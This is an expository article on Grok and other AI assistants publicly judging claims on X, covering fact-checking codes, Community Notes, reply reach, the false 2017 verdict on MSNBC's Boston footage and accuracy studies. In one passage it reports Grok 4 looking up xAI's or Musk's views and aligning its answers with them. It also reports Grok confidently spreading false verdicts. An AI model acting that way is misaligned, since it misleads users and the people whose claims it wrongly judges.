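# Corrections and retractions when AI assistants act as public fact-checkers

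## How professional fact-checking works and how AI assistants came to do it

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true. Journalists do two kinds. Reporters and editors check their own copy before it goes out, unseen by the audience. Specialist fact-checkers examine statements others have already made in public, such as a senator's figure or a stranger's video, and publish their findings as separate articles. Since March 2025, users of the social network X have also been able to ask Grok, the AI chatbot built into the site, to check a post by typing "@grok is this true?" under it. Grok replies publicly in the same thread, usually in about a minute.

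A *platform assistant* is a chatbot that answers under its own name inside a social network or search engine. Its *operator* is the company that runs it and can change or withdraw its answers. Grok's operator is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now also goes by SpaceXAI. A *public verdict* is a statement, visible to people other than the asker, that someone's claim is true, false or misleading.

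### Newsrooms, wire services and fact-checkers

A newsroom publishes to its own readers, viewers or listeners, so if it gets something wrong, it can reach most of the people it misled through the same site or bulletin.

A wire service mainly supplies news to other publishers. The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative. According to its chief executive, as reported in Easton's *What is AP?*, it gathers news in more than 100 countries and distributes it to thousands of outlets. AP says it produces 5,000 items a day. Outlets that subscribe to a wire service generally run its copy without checking it again, since they pay for copy they don't have to check.

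An error in a wire story can therefore spread to thousands of outlets. In November 2022 AP sent an alert, based on a single unnamed US intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. Thousands of news outlets received it, and some, including the rival wire service Reuters, repeated it on AP's authority, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack might have drawn in the whole alliance. Polish and allied experts concluded that the explosion was an accident, and Poland's prime minister wrote that Ukrainian air-defence missiles had come down on Polish soil. AP replaced its story with a correction note a day after the alert, Polskie Radio reported. That changed AP's own page but not the copies its clients held.

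Most fact-checking organizations are small. Of the 141 surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 60% were nonprofits and 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, more than twice as many as ten years earlier but below the 2024 peak of 464. Some publish only for their own readers, while others also review users' posts for platforms that pay them.

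Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and this affects how many they find true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional organizations and found that only 8% were "true". Editors look for claims that are spreading and that matter, and presumably for claims that seem false, though the paper does not establish which criterion explains the low figure. The one outlier was Wisconsin Watch, which answers assigned reader questions with a yes or a no. 74% of its verdicts were "true", which suggests that selection matters. Grok does not choose its questions either, and of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% true. Much of an assistant's work, then, is confirming things that people wrongly doubted, which professionals seldom do in print.

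### The two codes

Anybody can set up a website and call it a fact-checking service, so networks of fact-checkers have written codes of conduct and admit organizations one by one. A *signatory* is a fact-checking organization that a network has admitted under its code after outside assessors examined it.

The older code belongs to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit. The IFCN launched it on 15 September 2016 and began vetting applicants in January 2017 (*International Fact Checking Network fact checkers code of principles*, 2021), after Facebook had announced that it would accept only signatories as its outside fact-checkers. Under the current text, the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, an applicant must be a legally registered organization set up for fact-checking, and no state, party or politician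 may control its editorial work. Independent assessors test each applicant against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews their assessment. The criteria fall under five headings: non-partisanship, sources, funding and organization, method, and corrections. For example, signatories must show their evidence in enough detail for a reader to repeat the check, and must publish a corrections policy and follow it.

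Signatories also have to renew their certification. In 2024 the International Fact-Checking Network reviewed 226 applications, 165 of them renewals, and certified 116, according to Poynter's *As threats grow fact checkers double down on standards IFCN report finds*, which put the roster at 182 organizations. The network judges applicants' procedures at the time they apply. It warned that nobody should presume any further endorsement of a signatory's work, so a badge on a homepage doesn't guarantee that a given verdict is right.

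Europe's fact-checkers wrote a second code in 2022. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reported that 44 of the 45 organizations that voted on the final version approved it. To join the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which has over 60 members, an organization must be verified as complying with the code. Two external assessors examine each applicant, and an eleven-person governance body elected by existing members decides, according to the EFCSN's site. EFCSN members, too, must exist primarily to check facts. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot fits neither network's description of an applicant, so the codes as written do not apply to it.

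Some of the codes' influence on fact-checkers came from money. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world's total, that were taking part in the fact-checking programme of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in early 2025. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers in the United States. The programme formally ended only there, and more than half of the organizations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey still took part in it during 2025. But its average share of their revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year. Other companies have pulled back too. The EFCSN has reported that Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn withdrew from the fact-checking chapter of the European Union's code on disinformation.

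### Community Notes

Meta replaced paid fact-checkers in the United States with an approach that X already used. In X's Community Notes, users who meet the enrolment requirements write short notes on other people's posts, with an explanation and links to sources. Each writer marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm determines whether the note appears under the post.

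A note passes when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, not simply when it gets enough votes. The algorithm uses matrix factorization, a statistical technique that here treats each rating as the sum of four terms: a baseline, the rater's general generosity, the note's general helpfulness, and how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. It infers viewpoints from past ratings. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the praise and the note's helpfulness score stays low.

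X displays notes that flag a post as misleading but not notes that confirm a post is accurate, no matter how much raters like them. X plans to change this, according to documentation quoted by Wack and Warren. Raters from different camps also take time to agree, and often never do. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, 3.3% carried a displayed note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

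Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that Grok and Community Notes mostly deal with different posts. Even so, Grok may be drawing volunteers' effort away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's arrival. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months of data is a weak basis for a causal claim, and Indicator notes that the programme was already in gentle decline. X also began admitting AI note-writers in September 2025, and by early January 2026 they were producing roughly 18% of the notes that raters found helpful.

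### What happens when a user tags @grok

A user publicly replies to a post, tags "@grok", and usually asks something short. The request can appear directly under the original post or far down an argument between strangers. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled 41,735 of these exchanges from August to November 2025 and found that requests for fact-checks were more common deep in a thread. The paper identified "truth arbiter" as one of Grok's roles, in which Grok settles a question that several users disagree on. Grok replied to about 62% of the tags.

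The model behind Grok then receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator writes, followed by the user's words. SpaceXAI publishes the prompts for the @grok account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By editing a few lines of the prompt, the operator can change how every later reply comes out, including verdicts. In July 2025 xAI disclosed that when users asked its Grok 4 model "What do you think?", the model had been searching for what the company or Musk had said on the subject and aligning its answer with that. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced both the statement and the new line.

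The assistant may then search for material. According to X's help page *About Grok*, Grok determines whether to search public posts on X and whether to search the web. It adds what it finds to the text the model already has. This lets a chatbot comment on an event from the same morning, but it can also bring other users' rumours into the answer.

The model writes the reply by next-token prediction, repeatedly computing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next and adding one until the answer is complete. The reply then appears in the thread under Grok's name without an editor reading it first. Wack and Warren found that 30% of replies named a source or gave a link, 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 10% gave a verdict without mentioning any source. When Mei and colleagues looked for their sample again after 48 hours, some replies were gone. In most of the cases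 they spot-checked, this was because the asker's own post was gone too.

Each tag starts the process again, so an assistant can give conflicting answers about the same post. In the first days of the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an AI-generated video supposedly showing a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, compared those replies. Some denied the damage and others confirmed it, occasionally within the same minute, and some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a correction from the slower, human system of Community Notes appeared on the post, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. Grok began citing the note about a minute after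 its earliest sighting and did so 67 times, though a few replies still called the footage real.

### Why the answers can be fluent and false

Training a language model means adjusting it until it predicts human writing well, an objective that doesn't include checking whether sentences are true. True statements appear often and consistently in the training text, so the model reproduces many of them. When the text holds little about a subject, or an event is too recent to be in it, the model can still produce a plausible sentence, with a place name where one belongs and the assured tone of a news report. A reporter who hasn't checked a detail will often write around it, but a model may write in the same way whether or not its training text covered the subject. X warns on its help page that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

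Search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In a second case that DFRLab examined, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok found accurate reports of the war from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and, based on them, told users that the footage appeared to be real, although the reports had no bearing on whether this particular video was authentic.

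Grok does not always overreach. The same investigation examined more than 170 Grok replies about a viral post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of them, Grok said it could not verify the claim. But a sound answer and an unfounded one can look alike to a reader.

### Where users can tag an assistant now

Musk announced the feature on 7 March 2025, about two months after Meta's announcement about American fact-checkers. He wrote "Ask @grok is now live" in a post that the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC (2025) reproduced. Users could also put questions on X to an account run by Perplexity, an AI search company. Between February and September 2025, the two assistants received over 1.5 million fact-checking requests in English.

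On 12 March 2026, X restricted tagging Grok in threads to paying subscribers, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). By October, according to Wack and Warren, the restriction applied at times of high demand. Anyone can still read the replies.

Meta has been testing the same idea on Threads, its rival to X. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* described a test that began in May 2026 in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, where users can tag @meta.ai under a post and get a public reply. The public feature was still a test in those five countries in late July, and users there could mute the account but not block it, according to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026). So X remains the main place where an assistant publicly judges people's statements. Google's AI Overviews,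 the generated summaries above its search results, also assess claims, but they are shown to whoever runs the search and have no reply thread.

Signatories to a fact-checkers' code promise in advance how they will correct a false verdict about someone, while Grok's operator can publish the same verdict without having signed anything. Applying the whole code to operators would be a crude remedy, because parts of it assume an editor who picks the claims and has time to contact the person who made them, and neither fits a reply that takes 59 seconds. The question is which of these duties apply to any person or system that publicly judges what someone has said, and which apply only to the organizations that wrote them.

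## Public verdicts and how far they travel

To decide whether an operator owes anyone a correction, it helps to know what its assistant has published and who could read it. An assistant gives a public verdict when it judges a claim that a person or organization has made, in a reply that people other than the asker can read. An @grok reply saying that a senator's figure is wrong meets both conditions, but much of what chatbots write meets only one or neither.

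### What counts as a public verdict

X users can ask about a post privately or publicly, as Mei and colleagues describe. They can press a button at the top right of the post to open a private chat, or tag @grok and get a reply that anyone can read. The wording might be identical, but a wrong answer in the private chat misleads one person, and whoever wrote the post doesn't have to deal with it in front of an audience.

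A search summary is closer to the private answer, because only the person searching sees it. In *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put stills from a fake video into Google Lens, which searches by image. The AI overview replied that one still showed "a stabbing incident" on a train to London. If thousands of people run the same search, thousands may read the same error, so a summary can do as much harm as a public reply. It still isn't a public verdict, because each reader ran the search themselves and the answer doesn't appear under the claim it judges.

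Opinions fail the other condition. Mei and colleagues found that 12.8% of interactions with Grok asked for an opinion or advice, such as whether it was okay to date a co-worker or whether a financial firm had made a wise acquisition. A bad answer to either question doesn't declare anyone's factual claim false. But if Grok called the acquisition unwise because the firm had lied about its debts, the claim that it lied would be a verdict on the firm's statements.

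Plenty of users are joking when they ask for a fact-check, so what matters is whether the reply is joking too. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort users' requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Some people tag Grok only to mock a poster. If Grok answers a sarcastic "is this true?" with a serious judgement, bystanders will see a serious judgement, whatever the user meant.

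Screenshots are harder to classify. If a user privately asks a chatbot about a rival's claim and then posts a screenshot of the answer, the verdict becomes public, but the user published it and the operator may never learn that it exists. The operator can correct what its model tells later users, but it usually can't attach a notice to someone else's screenshot.

A reply in a public thread counts as visible even if only one person has seen it, because others can read it and nobody knows in advance which old replies will turn up again. Mei and colleagues saw users quote earlier Grok posts in an argument instead of tagging Grok again. Audience size matters for the separate question of how hard an operator should work to reach the people the reply misled.

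Wack and Warren classed 20% of the posts that Grok had answered as "mixed", a category that covers both partial judgements and non-committal ones. Only some of these replies contain a public verdict. A reply saying that a protest took place but that the attendance figure is wrong contains a verdict on the figure, while one that sets out evidence on both sides and settles nothing contains none. Any count of public verdicts is slightly uncertain because people disagree about which replies contain one. When two human coders read the same 100 replies, they agreed 99% of the time on the direction of those that both considered a clear true or false, but on only 84% across all the categories.

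Estimates of the share of Grok's interactions that involve fact-checking also vary. Mei and colleagues put it at 21.7%. Indicator, reporting on a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, gave 7.6% for Grok and Perplexity together. The two teams used different methods and studied different periods.

### Most replies reach almost nobody

Most false verdicts from AI assistants probably don't spread widely, although the case for holding assistants to professional rules often rests on the idea that they do. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected a random sample of 169,137 user prompts with Grok's replies, from the feature's launch on 7 March 2025 to 28 May. The median reply had 44 impressions, meaning that X had displayed it 44 times, and no likes, reposts or replies. Only 17.8% of the prompts in the sample asked Grok to verify something, so the median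 reach of verdicts alone may have been somewhat higher or lower. Mei and colleagues checked the replies in their own sample after 48 hours and found a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts that had started those threads.

Position and timing explain part of this. Nearly 80% of the prompts in *Asking Grok* were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers seldom look. Requests for verification came a median of six hours after the original post, when much of the attention had probably passed.

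However, Mei and colleagues found a mean of 147 views per reply, more than seven times their median. The half of replies with 20 views or fewer can account for at most 7% of all views. There were also roughly 13,000 to 14,000 replies in a typical hour, which at 147 views each comes to more than 45 million views a day. If fact-checks drew an average audience, they would make up about ten million of those. This rough estimate suggests that Grok's verdicts have a large total readership, even though a typical one has very few readers.

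Readers of Grok's public verdicts often have no human check to compare them with. Of the 69,157 posts that users asked about in *Asking Grok*, 635 eventually got a Community Note that raters found helpful. On 85.7% of these, somebody had invoked Grok before the note became visible. The first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to arrive. In Wack and Warren's later data, only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before the first request to Grok. Grok can therefore give readers a sound answer many hours before a note appears, but when it is wrong there is usually no note to contradict it, and most posts never get one.

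### The replies that do travel

Fact-check requests cluster under posts that are already spreading. In March 2026 Indicator launched the Grok-is-this-True Tracker, a public dashboard of the posts that draw the most English-language requests for a Grok fact-check. It shows the number of requests for each post, the median Grok verdict and any Community Note attached or proposed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, treats a burst of requests as a good sign that a post could contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, regardless of Grok's verdict. Grok gives its verdict repeatedly under such a post, so a reader who scrolls down may well see one, though the tracker doesn't count readers. Mantzarlis also lists breaking stories on which Grok confidently spread misinformation, including the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, and notes that X's head of product has publicly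 corrected Grok.

Users also share verdicts outside the original thread. The Quint, an Indian news site, described a woman on X who had cited a survey of rural schooling to support an argument. When others questioned her, she replied with a screenshot of a thread in which someone else had tagged Grok and Grok seemed to back her. Another user then put the question to Perplexity. Views of such screenshots don't count as impressions of the original reply, so the medians above exclude them.

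The best-documented example began on 18 October 2025, when crowds across the United States protested against President Trump under the slogan "No Kings". At about 11:35 a.m., the news channel MSNBC aired aerial footage of a huge crowd on Boston Common, and clips spread on X. The footage was genuine. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed the time of the broadcast with a television monitoring service and found similar views on four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire.

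An AI bot on X called Zesty Walnut Grackle had drafted a Community Note claiming that the video was from 2017. Raters never approved the draft and most users couldn't see it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). But Grok repeatedly told users that the footage was old. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, reporting for BBC Verify, concluded that Grok appeared to have taken the claim from the draft note. The note listed three links about protests in Boston in 2017, none of which supported its claim. Pro-Trump influencers and others then widely shared screenshots of the draft and of Grok's claim as proof that the protesters were misleading the public about their numbers.

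On 19 October Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, reshared Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren's post of the footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". In Alaska that morning, the commentator Suzanne Downing told Facebook users that MSNBC had been caught showing fake footage. Cole (2025) traced Downing's claim to Grok's error and reported two days later that she had not retracted the post, although Grok had reversed its verdict within hours. As a rough indication of scale, Colorado Pols, a political blog, quoted Sue O'Connell of NBC10 Boston: "15,000 likes here, thousands of shares there."

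It is uncertain how much of this Grok caused. CJR traces Cruz's post to screenshots of the draft note and doesn't mention Grok. PolitiFact, the fact-checking organization that published Jacobson and Tuquero's article, wrote only that Grok "might have contributed". The draft would probably have spread without Grok, but Grok appeared to confirm it. Someone who saw both screenshots could think that two independent sources agreed, when one had apparently copied the other.

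Grok eventually corrected its claim, and it began citing BBC Verify after a member of that team posted about the footage on X. The bot that wrote the draft also acknowledged its mistake. Senator Cruz's post disappeared from his account after PolitiFact rated it False.

The month before, Grok had made a very similar mistake in Britain. London's Metropolitan Police shared a video of a crowd at a rally on 13 September, and Grok and some users claimed it showed a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. Full Fact established in an article on 30 September 2025 that the police were right.

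So the premise holds for a small minority of false verdicts. These tend to concern a post that is already popular, and they spread furthest when people with followings of their own share them. To find them, an operator could start with the posts that draw the most requests, as the tracker does.

### What people ask Grok to check

In Wack and Warren's study, almost 90% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true. Only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% were about whether somebody had really said a quotation.

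Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of the replies on X that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests. They excluded posts that had since gone offline. They also excluded posts that were themselves replies, because Community Notes rarely deal with replies. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted Grok's answers by verdict, and two human coders checked a sample of its work.

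Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. The overall share also matches what the public expects. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, the median respondent guessed that Grok answers "true" between 45% and 54% of the time.

These are Grok's own verdicts, and some are wrong. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts independently, and it agreed with roughly four in five of Grok's clear verdicts. Grok's share of "true" verdicts, counted by request rather than by post, was 46.9%. Adjusting for the disagreements raised it to 50.2%, because the Perplexity model disagreed with Grok's "false" verdicts more often than its "true" ones. The overall share stays near half after the adjustment, but any particular verdict could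 still be wrong.

Overall, 8% of professional organizations' verdicts were "true", but that share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Among the 26 organizations with at least 500 published checks, the median share was 1.1%.

Community Notes don't confirm that accurate posts are accurate. X displayed notes on 3.3% of the posts in the sample, including 7.0% of those Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Even the notes displayed on posts Grok judged true were warnings. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample, and raters marked these helpful more often than warning notes (60.6% of the time against 50.0%), but X's rules kept all of them from appearing. For someone who doubts an accurate post on X, Grok is often the only source there that publicly confirms it.

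### Why confirming a true claim matters

A person can go wrong by believing a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Someone who dismisses a real flood warning may suffer more harm than someone who believes a fake one. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, covering 67 experimental articles, in which people were worse at recognizing true news than false news. They also cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues, in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible. Frequent debunking may make people slightly more doubtful of everything. Other experiments have found that confirming accurate content strengthens belief in it, though Wack and Warren did not observe whether the people who asked Grok accepted its answers.

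This is a point in the assistants' favour. An operator that reduced false verdicts by having its assistant only debunk claims would remove about half of what users come for.

### Answering whatever comes in

An editor who picks suspicious claims and an assistant that answers every question will make different mistakes, even if they are equally skilled. Suppose a checker gets one verdict in ten wrong, for true and false claims alike. If half of the claims it receives are true, then out of 1,000 verdicts it will call about 50 true claims false and about 50 false claims true. If only 8% are true, it will call about 8 true claims false and about 92 false claims true. These rates are invented, but at any fixed error rate, a checker that receives a larger share of true claims will call more of them false. An assistant with Grok's mix of questions will therefore wrongly accuse many more truthful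 people than a professional with the same error rate. MSNBC was wrongly accused in this way.

Editors can also drop a claim that no available evidence would settle, without anyone outside the newsroom knowing they considered it. Research that Wack and Warren cite lists checkability and available evidence among professionals' conditions for taking on a claim. People ask Grok about uncheckable claims too, and they do so in public.

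Users now choose what gets checked. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that people who sent requests to Grok leaned Republican and those who sent them to Perplexity leaned Democratic, according to Wack and Warren's summary. So which statements get checked depends partly on which party's supporters are tagging the assistants.

Users may tag an assistant partly to avoid a quarrel. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that disputed false claims on five heated subjects, including vaccines, climate change and election denial. Users wrote 50 of the corrections in their own words and made the other 50 through Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack on the user who made them, while none of the 50 made through Grok had.

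The gap between 72% and zero is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Grok may not be the cause. Caramancion counted asking Grok whether a claim was true as a correction, which is much milder than telling a stranger they are wrong. The sample also left out corrections that got no reply. Only attacks on the user counted, so the study would have missed any abuse aimed at Grok, and Mei and colleagues did find criticism of Grok in 7.9% of interactions.

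If asking Grok to judge a claim does protect the asker, it leaves the person who made the claim in an odd position. The asker only asked a question, so they have nothing to retract if the verdict turns out to be false.

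## False verdicts, how they are counted and what they do to belief

Grok was wrong when it told people that MSNBC's Boston footage was from 2017, as the record of the broadcast shows. Many of the posts people ask about are harder to judge. A post can get the event right and the number wrong, and two careful people can read the same evidence and label the post differently. A duty to correct therefore needs some way to tell errors from disputes. Without one, an operator could end up publishing a correction whenever somebody disagreed with its assistant, or treating every complaint as a difference of opinion and correcting nothing.

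### Wrong or merely disputed

A verdict is false if it labels a true claim false or a false claim true. In practice, this means clear evidence contradicts the verdict. If competent checkers with the same evidence still choose different labels, the verdict is disputed rather than false.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to grade AI answers about the news. Its raters, specialists with fact-checking experience, marked a claim false only when they found clear evidence against it. They marked all other claims true, including those where the evidence was ambiguous or there was legitimate disagreement.

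This rule favours whoever made the claim, so it matters whose claim is being judged. Suppose Grok calls a senator's disputed figure false. A rater who applied the rule to Grok's reply would pass it, because nobody can clearly show that the figure was right. But if Grok had applied the rule to the senator's claim, it couldn't have called the figure false. An operator that used the rule only to grade its own assistant would give itself a benefit of the doubt that the senator didn't get.

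The *NewsBench* raters also judged each claim by the information available on the day of the answer. This is a fair way to grade a model, but it's less suitable for deciding whether to publish a correction. AP's alert about Russian missiles was wrong when AP sent it, although the evidence came later. The alert misinformed readers even if AP could not have known it was wrong, though what AP could have known affects how much blame it deserves.

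When X displays a warning note on a post that Grok has called true, Grok and the note could both be right, because they may address different parts of the post. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of such notes dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail, and didn't dispute the central claim.

Finer labels create more room for disagreement. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of how well 15 language models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, using six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model that picks the label next to PolitiFact's has missed the rating, but few people would demand a retraction for an error that small.

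How researchers count "I'm not sure" can change a result even more. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), an early ChatGPT model checked 40 political headlines, half of them true. It was right about 21, wrong about 4 and unsure about 15. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed the data, counted each "unsure" as a mistake, and put the model's accuracy at 52%. On the 25 headlines where the model gave a verdict, it was right 84% of the time. The four false verdicts, one headline in ten, are what matter for a duty to correct. In all four, ChatGPT had called a true headline false.

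### What agreement with professionals measures

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the largest study of real requests, has appeared in more than one version, and its main accuracy result changed between versions. The first, released in February 2026, covered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X, and compared the assistants' ratings with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another more often, 64.0% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant.

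The September 2026 version has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren's summary, it counts 1,555,275 requests, and three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

Grok's shortfall thus shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. With 188 posts, chance alone could move either percentage by about seven points, so the remaining gap doesn't show that Grok-3 did worse than a professional or that the two were equally good. About half of the change occurred because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less on the larger sample. The choice of model may also matter. In the February version, the Grok models that programmers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than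 the bot on X did, and their score wasn't significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

When Grok and a fact-checker disagree, either one may be mistaken, or neither. Grok's agreement rate of 57.9% therefore does not show that it was wrong 42% of the time. The same subtraction would make the professionals wrong 41% of the time.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every post has one right label out of three (true, false or mixed), and each professional finds it with probability *p*. Suppose also that professionals make their mistakes independently and are equally likely to land on either wrong label. Two professionals then agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

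agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² / 2

For this to equal 59.3%, *p* must be about 75%. A perfect checker would agree with a professional only 75% of the time, so the subtraction would give it an error rate of 25%. If Grok finds the right label with probability *g*, its agreement with a professional is *gp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*) / 2. Setting that to 57.9% makes *g* about 73%. In this model Grok is wrong on 27% of posts, compared with 25% for the professionals.

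These aren't estimates of anyone's real error rate, because the assumptions are too simple. Some posts have no single right label, so disagreement about them isn't error. Grok and a professional may also agree and both be wrong because they trusted the same mistaken news report. To measure Grok's actual errors, researchers would need posts whose accuracy had been settled by later evidence.

Professionals agree far more often about claims they have chosen themselves. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets under which users had posted links to professional fact-checks. When a tweet had several links, an average of 97.9% of the verdicts matched the majority. This measure gives higher figures than comparing verdicts in pairs, and some users may have linked to the same article, but the gap between 97.9% and 59.3% is still large. Selection probably explains much of it, since fact-checking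 organizations look for claims that evidence can settle, while the hired fact-checkers had to label posts that X users had asked about.

Renault and colleagues also found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one said true and the other said false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply, for instance because one gave an intermediate verdict. Without that third, the two agreed on at most 79% of posts, close to the four in five that Wack and Warren found when they had a Perplexity model check Grok's clear verdicts.

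The direct contradictions reveal errors without any human judge. If both assistants were judging the same claim, and the claim had an answer, one of them must have been wrong. Grok or Perplexity would then have given a false verdict on about one post in seven, though we can't tell which of them did. Even if only one request in twenty had ended in a false verdict, there would have been about 78,000 false verdicts between February and September 2025.

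### Tests with a known answer

Other researchers avoid the problem of disagreement by starting with claims they already know to be false. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR did this with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each: a neutral one, along the lines of "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so NPR and NewsGuard asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it.

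NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August, reports that on average the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to reject the story at the start, accurately analyse the premise or sourcing at some point, and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did only some of this as "muddled" and counted them as failures.

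Meta AI gave one muddled answer when NewsGuard asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had received medical treatment in France and stayed there illegally. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Six paragraphs down, Meta AI added that it couldn't find any official confirmation. A reader who got that far would have had some doubt about the story, but would still have falsely believed that a respected magazine had reported it.

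NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed on most of theirs. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that questions like these are rare. If they are, few people will see the wrong answers.

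An earlier audit had a similar result. In January 2026 NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, on ten provably false claims in the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The two results are not evidence of improvement, because the later test used different claims, fewer chatbots and its own scoring rules.

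Every claim in both tests was false. A chatbot that answered "no, that's false" to everything would have got a perfect score from NewsGuard, and it would have done very well with NPR if it had added a sensible sentence about sourcing. On X, where Grok judges about half of the posts true, the same chatbot would often call true posts false. So these tests measure how well a chatbot resists propaganda, but they can't detect when it calls a true claim false, which is the kind of error that hurt MSNBC. They also tested chatbots that people consult privately. Renault and colleagues' February comparison suggests that the bot that replies in public on X may do worse.

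A single round of questions can't show whether an assistant would give the same answer the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and scored their replies against prepared answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated rules as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An outdated answer may once have been true, so somebody has to establish when the rule changed before calling it a false verdict.

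### Checking Grok in wartime

Audits like these use questions that researchers wrote, whereas studies of Grok during wars use its replies to real users, at a time when footage spreads before anyone has checked it. The DFRLab study of June 2025 is out of date as a measure of what Grok can do, but it is still a good example of the method. Of roughly 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June, the researchers linked nearly 130,000 to the war between Israel and Iran. Almost half of these concerned misinformation and verification.

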